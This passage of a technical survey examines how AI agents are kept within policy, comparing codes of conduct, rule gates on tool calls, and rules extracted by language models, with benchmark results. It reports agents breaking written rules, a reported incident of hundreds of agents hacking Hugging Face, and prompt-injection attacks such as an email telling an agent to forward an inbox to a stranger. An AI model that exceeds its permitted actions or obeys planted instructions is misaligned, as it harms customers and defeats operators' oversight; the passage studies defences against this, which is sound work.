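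Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, puts more weight on fixed limits. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the draft includes red lines that neither users nor the companies deploying a model can override. Models may not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deceive people to escape oversight, or resist shutdown by authorised people. They must also stay within the scope the operator requested, and any agents they delegate work to must follow limits at least as strict.

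The argument for such limits is that an agent may go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Microsoft's draft code therefore treats any violation as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, pointed to the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. If a good result could make up for a broken rule, a capable agent could always look for a reason to make an exception. In customer service, for example, if an agent exceeds its refund limit when a customer is upset enough, other customers will soon pretend to be upset.

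There is no evidence yet on whether the code works. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft had not used the draft in training and planned to publish a revised version in late 2026 to guide its models from 2027.

The two companies' approaches differ less than their emphasis suggests. OpenAI's Spec keeps firm safety boundaries and lets developers, then users, direct the model within them. Microsoft's red lines fix the response, but a model often still needs judgment to recognise when one applies. For example, a request for code that scans a network could come from an attacker or the network's owner. A shutdown order is simpler, because software can check whether the person who gave it has the authority. Both documents also work through training, which can make a violation less likely but can't rule it out, whereas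 a gate can do so for a particular tool call.

### Searching prose rules for contradictions

A program can't search OpenAI's Model Spec for gaps and conflicts as it would search a table, but researchers can look for symptoms of them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) did this for the version of the Spec in use at the time. Most of the team belonged to Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, or to Anthropic's fellowship program.

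They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. For example, one user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The models also wrote slanted versions, in which the user clearly favours one value. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the team had more than 410,000 requests.

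Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Another run of one of these models scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 for extreme opposition to 6 for extreme support. The disagreement D about a request is the larger of two standard deviations:

> D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

If D is at least 1.5, two of the models must differ by at least three points, the distance from neutral to either extreme. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 caused substantial disagreement among most of the models.

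That alone doesn't reveal a fault in the Spec, because different companies train their models to behave differently. The team therefore looked at five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the Spec. Three models from different companies judged the answers against the Spec's full text, and an answer failed if most of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Source of 1,000 sampled requests | At least one model fails | All five fail |
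| --- | --- | --- |
| all requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| high disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| high disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues sorted requests by how much OpenAI's models disagreed. The share that all five models failed rose from 0.7% among requests with the least disagreement to 9.7% among those with the most. If five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer can satisfy them, which would make the case a conflict. When the researchers read through such cases, they did find principles that contradicted each other. In other cases, very different answers all passed, and the Spec was too coarse to favour any of them, which is closer to a gap.

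This evidence is weaker than a solver's. Five models from one company may share a flaw from training that makes them all fail even when the rules are consistent. The judges also often disagreed. Any two gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If an objection from any one judge fails an answer, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. Much of this disagreement came from different readings of the Spec's wording, which is another example of Hart's open texture.

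The requests were also meant to be difficult, so these percentages don't predict failures in ordinary use, and OpenAI has since revised the Spec. Testing even 410,000 requests can reveal faults but can't establish that none remain, whereas the check of the repaired refund table covered all 4,000 configurations. A company could still use this method on the part of its policy that stays in prose by giving several models the same awkward cases and rewriting the rules they disagree on.

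### Which rules are worth writing in advance

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow treated the choice between rules and judgment as a question of cost. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers settle what it allows before anyone drives, whereas a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard because a court settles what it means afterwards. Rules cost more to write, while standards cost more each time someone has to apply them or predict how a court will. Rules are therefore cheaper overall for situations that occur often and in similar forms, and standards for those that are rare or varied.

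By this reasoning, if an agent applies a $100 limit to thousands of refunds a month, it is worth spending an afternoon deciding how to treat a refund of exactly $100. An unusual request, such as one from someone settling a dead relative's account, probably doesn't justify its own row. The table can send it to a member of staff, who applies a standard.

Kaplow was writing about courts and officials, who take time to judge a case. A language model can apply a standard in seconds for very little money, which weakens the case for writing rules. But the company still has to find the wrong judgments in its logs, and the cost of those mistakes matters too. A refund limit therefore belongs in the table even if the model usually applies it correctly. The ban on unrequested compensation can stay in the prompt if a row in the table caps how much the agent can pay.

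## Experiments with hand-written rule gates

A gate on the refund function can stop an agent from breaking the $100 limit, but the customer may still leave without help. Several research teams have put gates in front of an agent's tools and measured how often the agent breaks rules and how often it completes its task. In the experiments below, people wrote the rules or corrected rules that a language model had drafted.

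### Four gates for an airline agent

Reddy and colleagues ran the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench five times each with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Without gates, the model succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%). In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error.

The team then added four gates. One allows a cancellation only if the rules on fares, booking time, insurance and flown flights permit it. Another checks baggage changes against the customer's allowance. The third blocks any change to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocks any change to a record the agent hasn't read in the current session.

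With the gates, gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 105 of 250 runs (42.0%). When the team repeated the comparison with 15 new runs per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, almost the same gain as in the first comparison. The agent also became more consistent, with pass^5 rising from 8.0% to 26.0%.

Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

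In one task, the customer lies to the agent to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gpt-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 agents passed this task in all 16 attempts with gates, and at most once in 16 without them. The gate reads the booking record, so the customer's lies don't affect its decision.

A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. The gates blocked calls in 43 of its 250 runs, so this model also attempted changes that the policy forbids. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and the team didn't replicate the result.

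Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks throughout, so we don't know how well the gates would work on new ones. They also didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have achieved the same gain. The gain also depends a lot on the choice of tasks. It was 30 points on eight tasks selected because they often provoke these violations.

### Checking whether each gate was right

The team also audited every blocked call in tests of five candidate gates, the four they kept and one they later dropped. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution does not include that call.

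| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| unread record | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| basic economy (left out) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate blocked 40 legitimate changes and only two forbidden ones. A completeness check wouldn't find this error.

Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 12-point improvement to the cancellation gate. Removing it from the set of five lowered success by about 2 points, while removing any other gate raised success by 3 to 6 points. But a 2-point drop is small compared with the overall gain. All 161 of the gate's blocks were correct, which is better evidence that it helped.

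A company can measure a gate's precision before letting it block anything. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes a policy service with an "observe" mode, which records what each rule would have decided but lets every call proceed. Staff could review those records and find a gate like the baggage one before it affected customers.

Even a correct block doesn't guarantee a good result. In one task, a gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which didn't find a permitted alternative and failed all five times. GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks in which gates blocked its calls.

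Gates also added little where the tools already checked their own preconditions. On eight retail tasks, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37. Chance could explain the drop, but one gate probably contributed by mistakenly blocking corrected calls that the retailer's tool would have accepted. On a function-calling benchmark where bad calls usually return errors, a gate that checked the format of calls blocked none in 200 test cases.

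### Three benchmarks with and without gates

Hong and colleagues found that code can enforce 74% of the rules in three benchmarks, then tested gates on the same benchmarks. The agents had the full policy in their prompts both with and without gates. To count violations without gates, the team ran the same checks in the background and recorded each violation without blocking it.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks with a violation, no gates | Success, no gates | Success, gates |
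| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, manipulative users | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With gates, the violation rate was zero in every row because the same code defined the violations and blocked them. The more useful findings are how often the agents broke written rules without gates, and that success didn't fall when the gates were on.

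The gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are unlikely to be due to chance, but those on the 50 airline tasks could be. Some of the gated tools also required extra information, which might by itself have changed the agent's behaviour. For example, the airline's cancellation tool required a user number so that the gate could check who owned the ticket. CAR-bench required no extra information, and GPT-5 still had its largest gain there.

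The medical tests also tried general tools that let GPT-5 send any web request to the records system. GPT-5 broke rules in 39% of tasks with these tools and 23% with eight specific ones, so replacing general tools with narrower ones may prevent some violations before anyone writes a gate. However, the success rate was slightly higher with the general tools, at 64% against 59%, and the gated version's 67% was not clearly better than the general tools' 64%.

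### Why blocking a call can help the agent succeed

A forbidden cancellation usually causes a τ²-bench run to fail, because the database can no longer end in the correct state. If a gate blocks the call, the agent may still handle the request correctly.

The gate's error message can also help an agent correct its plan. Hong and colleagues read their agents' transcripts and found that the agents often used the message this way. For example, a refund agent that proposes $250 and receives "over $100, transfer to staff" learns that it should transfer the case.

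*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the message contributes. The researchers wrote 45 rules for the three τ²-bench domains in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, by correcting a model's drafts by hand. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions.

| Condition | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| no gate | 72.7% |
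| gate returns only a denial | 68.9% |
| gate returns the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% |

Denying calls without an explanation lowered success by more than chance would easily explain. The drop was smaller when the gate gave an explanation, and could be due to chance. Explanations also reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, partly because agents repeated the same forbidden call less often. Compared with no gate, the gate with explanations raised Qwen3.5-2B's success by 4.4 points but lowered Qwen3.8-27B's by 6.5.

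These gates had less damage to prevent than those of Reddy and colleagues. Without a gate, the Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden changes to the database, in 28 of 1,390 runs. Preventing such rare violations can't raise the success rate much, while each unnecessary block can still make a run fail. Two of the 45 rules were also stricter than the benchmark's policy.

### Languages for writing the rules

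A company could write each gate as a separate function, but a common rule format makes a collection of gates easier to read and change. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. A refund rule might look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger IssueRefund
check amount_over_100
enforce user_inspection
end
```

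The developer defines the predicate `amount_over_100` in Python. The response `user_inspection` pauses the agent and requests a person's approval for the action. In customer service, a staff member would have to give this approval, since customers would approve their own refunds. Other responses stop the agent, run a specified action or make the model reconsider its plan.

An AgentSpec rule, like a row in a decision table, applies only if all its conditions hold. If several rules match, AgentSpec carries out all their responses in turn. If none matches, it allows the action by default.

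Wang and colleagues tested the language on agents that control robots, write code and drive. Without rules, the household robot agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, but with rules it carried out none. Its success rate on safe instructions fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules.

The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the code agent tried to run in response to risky requests. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, found 58 harmless and let them run, so about one in six flags was false. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results show that the language can express such rules, but not that a rule writer would foresee the risks.

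*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule language designed mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool depending on the calls' arguments. As in Cedar, "forbid" rules take precedence and a call that matches no rule is blocked. A blocked call can end the run, go to a person for a decision or return an explanation to the agent.

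With GPT-4o and no defence, attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time on the ASB benchmark and 39.9% of the time on AgentDojo. Hand-written rules reduced the ASB rate to zero, and rules that a model proposed and a person reviewed did the same on AgentDojo. These tests measure resistance to attackers. An agent that misreads a refund policy is a different problem, because the forbidden call may use the same tool that the customer's request requires.

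### Results with newer models

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, tested AgentSpec rules on τ²-bench with four newer models. The airline results, from one attempt at each of 50 tasks, were:

| Model | Tasks completed, no gate | Tasks completed, AgentSpec | Runs without a violation, no gate | Runs without a violation, AgentSpec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% | 60% | 64% | 84% |
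| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 50% | 58% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 56% | 58% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 62% | 82% | 86% |

Without a gate, even Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules in 18% of runs. AgentSpec reduced violations for every model, but only GPT-5.4-mini completed more tasks. The two-point differences in completion rate for the other models are one task each. On the retail tasks, AgentSpec barely changed the share of runs with violations, and three of the four models completed fewer tasks.

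The remaining violations were probably cases that the AgentSpec rules didn't cover. He et al. counted violations using their own formal rules, including 24 for the airline. Their system, Soteria, enforces those same rules, so its perfect compliance score is again a result of the design.

Soteria also makes the agent write a plan, which a program checks before the agent calls any tools. If the gate later blocks a call, the agent can look in the plan for a permitted next step. With Claude Opus 4.6, this raised task completion from 64% to 88% on the airline tasks and from 53.5% to 90.4% on the retail tasks. It also raised the average cost of an airline task from about $0.32 to $0.80. A gate combined with a plan may help a capable model much more than a gate alone, though these figures come from single attempts.

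### One policy in three forms

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) wrote the same security policy as logic rules, as ordinary Python code with scores and thresholds, and as instructions for the language model gpt-oss-120b. All three versions received the same facts about each proposed action and decided whether to allow it.

Some of the 20 test scenarios involved actions that were dangerous only in combination. For instance, an agent might be allowed to query a database and to update a project on GitHub, a code-hosting site, but not to send the database's records there. The three $100 requests in the refund example are also dangerous only in combination.

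All three versions decided all 20 scenarios correctly. The researchers had designed the scenarios and the policy together, so the perfect scores mainly show that each version implemented the policy as intended. When they removed the explicit rules from gpt-oss-120b's prompt but kept the facts, it got 15 right, blocking four permitted actions and allowing one forbidden action. When they removed the Python version's rules about combinations, it got 16 right and allowed four forbidden workflows.

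The experiment shows that even a model with good facts needs the policy spelled out. It doesn't show that logic is more accurate than Python, because the logic rules weren't weakened in the same way. The advantages of the logic rules are that they give the same answer every time and show which rule produced it. The model needed about 2,700 input tokens (short pieces of text) per decision.

The versions differed more in another test, where they decided which of 16 tools to admit. Half the tools were malicious. With the most detailed evidence, the logic rules and gpt-oss-120b each admitted one malicious tool, with restrictions, and rejected two harmless ones. The Python version rejected all the malicious tools but also five of the eight harmless ones.

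### What happens when a gate fails

A gate can crash, lose its database connection or read a record that lacks a field it needs. When this happens, Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, meaning they let the call through. A refund gate built this way would stop enforcing the refund limit while the fault lasted.

LeanGuard instead fails closed, blocking the call if any relevant check produces an error. For example, if an account's fraud flag were missing, LeanGuard would block the refund, whereas Cedar would skip the "forbid" rule that tests the flag.

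LeanGuard fails closed, so it also stops calls when there is a fault in the software that connects it to the benchmark. In the τ²-bench runs with Qwen models, 72 of the 1,702 calls it stopped were blocked because of such faults rather than a decision under the policy.

Some software fails open in ways that are easy to miss. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines an optional policy checker in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The checker asks a model whether a proposed call complies with a security policy. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the checker returns "allow". Two later guards would block the call if they received an error, but they receive "allow" instead.

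The setting may also be a default that nobody has reviewed. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a policy service that by default lets calls run when it can't be reached, after recording each one. The service's documentation recommends blocking them instead for agents whose rules are meant to be enforced, so the company has to change the setting itself.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, blocks ordinary actions when its policy checker fails but can keep a few emergency actions available, such as stopping or asking for human help. This avoids both letting everything through and stopping all work. A refund agent could likewise keep the ability to transfer a case to staff. It would then escalate every case the gate couldn't evaluate, as with a cautious "otherwise" row in a decision table.

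The logs should separate these cases from ordinary approvals and refusals. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) recommends a third status, "unevaluated", because counting a check that produced no result as compliance makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

### Which systems looked for gaps and conflicts

Most of these systems handle gaps and conflicts by a fixed convention rather than checking for them. Progent, for example, gives "forbid" rules precedence. *Route Before Response* (2026), a design for customer-service software, orders its rules by priority and ends with an "otherwise: allow" row, which can hide a gap.

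Hong and colleagues tested each gate against benchmark data, which can reveal mistakes in the cases tested but can't rule out mistakes in other cases. Ravindran and Deochake state that their logic rules don't prove that the policy is complete. LeanGuard includes machine-checked proofs that the program applies its rules correctly, but Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that these proofs wouldn't catch a rule that someone had left out or translated wrongly.

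Progent uses an SMT solver to check the rules themselves. When a model proposes a new version of a policy, the solver determines whether the new version would permit any call that the old one blocked. If so, the change needs approval. This catches an accidental increase in the agent's permissions, but not a gap or conflict that was already in the old version.

Soteria comes closest to the checks described for decision tables. At each branch of the agent's plan, a solver tests whether at least one option applies in every case that could reach that branch. A plan that covered bookings less than 24 hours old and more than 24 hours old, but not exactly 24 hours old, would fail this test, as the original refund table does at $100. The solver also looks for steps the agent could never reach.

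He and colleagues measured the effect of this plan check on the airline tasks, counting only tasks completed without a violation as successes. Adding the check raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 44% to 46% and left Gemini 3 Flash's at 32%. After a further change to how the agents built their plans, adding the gate raised success from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. The plan check also tested compliance with the policy, so only part of its small effect can come from the search for missing branches.

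Soteria applies this search to plans that the agent writes for each conversation, while a company would apply it once to the policy behind all those plans. None of these experiments compares an agent whose policy has passed a check for gaps and conflicts with one whose policy hasn't.

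## Experiments with rules that language models extract from policy documents

Somebody has to write a gate's rules and revise them whenever the policy changes. A company could use a language model to translate the policy document into rules before deployment. The gate would still run without a model, but it would enforce any mistakes the model made in translation.

### Decision tables generated from Dutch law

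The most direct evidence comes from decision tables in public use. People in the Netherlands can check on a government website whether an activity, such as building a wind turbine, requires a permit. The website uses DMN models that experts wrote from the country's Environment and Planning Act. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) compares 95 of these official models with models that GPT-5.1 generated from the same legal text. Fifty of the official models determine which regulations apply to an activity, and the other 45 determine whether a permit application or notification meets the requirements.

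Graus tried four kinds of input: the legal text alone, the text with labels marking who does what to whom, the text with a list of the official model's inputs and outputs, and the text with both additions. Every prompt also included a different official model as an example. GPT-5.1 generated each model five times from each kind of input, for a total of 1,900 attempts.

| Input to GPT-5.1 | Similarity, regulation models | Similarity, requirement models | Agreement on test scenarios |
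| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| legal text | 0.315 | 0.356 | not tested |
| text and role labels | 0.320 | 0.430 | not tested |
| text, inputs and outputs | 0.433 | 0.549 | 51.3% |
| text and both additions | 0.432 | 0.551 | 53.1% |

The similarity score compares the shapes of two models by the paths that connect their inputs, tables and outputs. Giving GPT-5.1 the inputs and outputs raised the score by 37% for the regulation models and 54% for the requirement models. Role labels helped only with the requirement models, and made no noticeable difference once GPT-5.1 had the inputs and outputs. Users of Prologa, the table editor described earlier, also start by listing the inputs. But Graus took the lists from the official models, whereas a company with no existing table would have to write its own lists.

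Graus measured agreement by running the official and generated models on the same combinations of inputs. This was practical for 58 of the 95 models, with 13,080 combinations in total. Both models also had to have the same inputs, so Graus tested only the two conditions that specified the inputs. We therefore don't know how much the lists improved the decisions themselves. An average agreement of 51% to 53% is poor, especially because the requirement models output yes or no, so a wrong model can often agree by chance.

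The average may understate what GPT-5.1 can do because rare combinations of inputs count as much as common ones, and 17 of the 24 regulation models in the test contain a placeholder input that is always false in practice. Without those 17, agreement on the regulation models rose from 42.6% to 57.3%, though only seven models remained. GPT-5.1's results also varied between attempts. In the best of its five attempts, it matched 19 of the 58 official models on every combination, and 29 on at least 90% of combinations. A company with no official model for comparison wouldn't know which attempt was the best.

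A generated model's similarity to the official version does not reliably show how often the two agree. One generated model about wind-turbine noise had a similarity of 0.85 to the official version but agreed with it on only 30% of combinations. Another, about alarm systems, had a similarity of 0.37 but agreed on all of them, even though it used two tables and the official version used nine. Many of the official tables only pass a value on unchanged, and GPT-5.1 usually left these out.

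Graus didn't search the generated tables for gaps or conflicts. A search might have found some of the errors, but the wind-turbine tables could be complete and consistent and still give the wrong answer most of the time.

### How NOMOS extracts rules

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, extracted gate rules from the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench and counted the defects. Their program, NOMOS, works in four passes:

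1. It splits the policy document into clauses and records where each one came from.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. NOMOS repeats this pass five times, because the model's answers vary.
3. Ordinary code checks every proposed rule, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five runs produced.
4. NOMOS writes out the remaining rules with their source clauses and a report of every repair and rejection.

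The model has to choose each rule's conditions from a closed list of 34 predicates, which covers the benchmark's three domains, and it can only name tools that exist. For example, it turned the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the flight-change tool when `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true.

The model also has to phrase every rule as "block when" some condition holds, and NOMOS then works out whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely and sometimes reversed them, blocking the permitted case. Yu and colleagues report that these reversals disappeared with the closed list, but a rule in a third domain was still backwards, so the list doesn't prevent all of them.

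A person still has to prepare the list of predicates, writing the code that evaluates each one and recording which tools can satisfy it and which arguments it reads. The checks in the third pass use only these records and the published descriptions of the tools, so they need no solver and take milliseconds.

### Rules that could never work

The retailer's policy requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation by finding their user number from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look up user numbers, until the agent had authenticated the customer. No agent could have authenticated anyone under this rule, so every conversation would have failed.

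NOMOS detects this by looking up the tools that can satisfy a rule's condition and checking whether the rule blocks any of them. If it does, NOMOS exempts those tools from the rule. Here, the authentication requirement still applied to ten other tools. The other checks are similarly simple.

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rule blocks the tools that satisfy it | authentication | 0 | 4 | unblock those tools |
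| The rule requires confirmation for a tool that changes nothing | a "yes" before checking a flight's status | 5 | 0 | limit the rule to tools that change data |
| The predicate reads an argument the tool doesn't have | an insurance condition on the flight-change tool | 8 | 1 | remove the tool from the rule |
| No available tool can satisfy the rule | authentication at the airline, which has no tool for it | 5 | 0 | reject the rule |
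| The rule applies to every tool and can't be narrowed | a compensation rule that names no tool | 11 | 2 | reject the rule |
| Total defective | | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 | |

Another check detects pairs of rules that require contradictory states for the same tool, such as an order that is both pending and delivered. After the checks, NOMOS dropped three airline rules and one retail rule that lacked a majority and merged duplicates, which left ten airline rules and five retail rules. The 79 and 53 proposals came from five runs over the same text, so the counts can include the same misunderstanding several times.

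Yu and colleagues also collected a new set of proposals with all the checks disabled, to see what would happen. In the resulting gates, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could never have worked. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 proposals for the airline read an argument that the tool didn't have, and one of its final rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the agent performed an authentication that it had no tool for.

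These checks resemble the fast name checks that Preece and Shinghal recommended for expert systems. The checks don't detect gaps. The model proposed rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retailer policy's 12. If the model missed a clause, the gate allows whatever that clause forbids.

### Fewer violations

Yu and colleagues then used the rules as a gate on an agent based on gemma-4-26B, the same small Google model that had extracted them. They counted violations with separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer, so that the gate's own rules did not define what counted as a violation.

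| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to tools that change data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Runs that succeeded | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that succeeded without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

This is strong evidence that extracted rules can prevent violations, because the hand-written rules could also reveal clauses that the model had missed. Two such clauses accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations. One limits where the agent can send a refund, and the other forbids exchanging an item for an identical one.

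How much the gate helps depends on how one reads the confirmation rule. The hand-written rules require a new "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the violation rates without the gate are lower, at 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the retailer, and the gate reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%. On that reading, the gate barely changes the share of retail runs that succeed without a violation.

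In both domains, the change in the ordinary success rate could be due to chance. The airline agent became more consistent, with pass^4 rising from 21.2% to 34.4%, and this change is unlikely to be due to chance. The ten extracted airline rules did at least as well as a gate with the 16 hand-written rules, which had a success rate of 42.8%. But the extraction relied on predicates that a person had already written, and writing those predicates is part of the work of writing a gate by hand.

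### Legitimate work that the rules blocked

One of the airline rules had an error that none of the checks could detect. The airline doesn't let customers change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it does let them upgrade the cabin. The same tool makes both changes, so the rule extracted from "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" also blocked upgrades.

The hand-written rules contain the same error. When Yu and colleagues applied both sets to the runs without a gate, the extracted rules refused 228 calls, and the hand-written rules refused all of them too. This agreement hid the error, because comparing two independent sets of rules is a poor way to find a misreading they share. Yu and colleagues found it only after a second language model reviewed refused calls against the full policy and they compared its objections with the records.

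Extracted rules blocked far more legitimate work on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. AgentDojo has no policy documents, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four areas and extracted three or four rules from each.

| Area | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | Attacks that succeeded, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
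| banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The main rule in each area lets the agent send or change something only if the user has named the target. In banking, the target can also be someone the customer has paid before. The rule stops an injected instruction to pay a stranger, but in Slack users often ask the agent to act on something it has to find first. If a user asks for a summary of an article that a colleague posted, the agent has to open a link that the user never typed. The rule treats that link the same as one an attacker planted. The losses in Slack and office work are too large to be due to chance, but those in banking and travel could be.

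### Replaying recorded conversations

The phone company's policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. From this clause, the model produced the opposite rule, which blocked payment requests while the customer had an overdue bill. The rule was still well formed, since its predicate and tool existed and nothing prevented the condition from changing.

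NOMOS caught this error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had succeeded, and calculating which calls the new rules would have refused. The backwards rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same rule also correctly prevented the agent from restoring a suspended phone line while a bill was overdue, and it would have refused none of the 44 calls to restore a line. NOMOS therefore flagged the rule only for payment requests. Removing the whole rule would also have removed the protection against restoring lines too early.

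A company could use this test for any gate or decision table. For example, it could run last month's refund requests through a new table and inspect the cases where the table's result differs from the decision that staff consider correct. If somebody had swapped "approve" and "refuse", the mistake would be obvious after a few requests.

The only evidence for the test is this one error, which Yu and colleagues found while developing NOMOS. They set the threshold for flagging a rule at 90% of calls because of this error. On the airline tasks, the gate would have refused 31 of 43 flight changes in successful runs, which is below the threshold, so the test didn't flag the error about cabin upgrades. Most refusals in the replay occurred because the agent had made a second change after a single "yes", and in a live conversation the agent could have asked again.

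Replaying successful runs also can't reveal a missing rule, because it counts only refusals. A new policy may have no recorded conversations to replay.

### Two rules that block each other

NOMOS checks each rule separately to see whether it blocks the tools that satisfy its condition. Suppose one rule blocks the account lookup until the agent has verified the customer's identity, and another blocks the identity check until the agent has looked up the account. Both rules pass because neither blocks the tool that satisfies its own condition, but together they make both tools permanently unavailable.

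Yu and colleagues confirmed that this can happen by writing two such rules with NOMOS's own predicates. The gate loaded them without any warning.

A program could find these deadlocks by first listing the tools that no rule blocks at the start of a conversation. It would then work out which conditions the listed tools can satisfy, add any tools this makes available, and repeat until the list stopped growing. Any tool not on the list would be unreachable. Lockheed's CHECK program searched for similar loops in expert systems.

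### Comparing rules with the meaning of the policy

Several other pipelines are more complex than NOMOS. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had one model write rules in Cedar, Amazon's access-control language. Cedar's own tools then check for invalid syntax, names that don't match the agent's tools, rules that have no effect, and rules that conflict. A second model compares the rules with the original policy. If either check finds a problem, the first model tries again.

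Cedar's tools compare the rules only with one another and with the list of tools, so they can't detect a misread clause, such as a $100 limit extracted as $1,000. The second model could detect this error but might repeat the first model's mistake.

Mondl and colleagues used the 88 medical rules from Hong and colleagues' experiment and replayed its agents' recorded runs. The Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs in which hand-written gates had already prevented every violation they covered. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to the Cedar rules' wider coverage, because the hand-written gates enforced only 23 of the 88 rules.

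However, they counted blocked runs without checking whether the blocks were correct. Across conditions, the Cedar rules blocked between 94% and 100% of runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The agents may have broken a rule nearly every time, since the two rules that applied most often require them to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before a change. But a gate that blocked every change would also score 100% on this measure.

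FORGE, a system first circulated as PCAS, has a model translate the policy into Datalog, a language for logical rules. According to Yu and colleagues, FORGE can search these rules for contradictions, redundancy, and rules that never apply, as the expert-system checkers did. It also compares the rules with the source clauses to find clauses without a rule and rules that don't follow from their clause. A person then reviews the result. These comparisons could catch a misreading that checking the rules alone would miss. FORGE raised success on six selected airline and retail tasks from 52 of 90 attempts to 88 of 90. But there are no published counts of the errors each check found, and six selected tasks are weak evidence about a whole policy.

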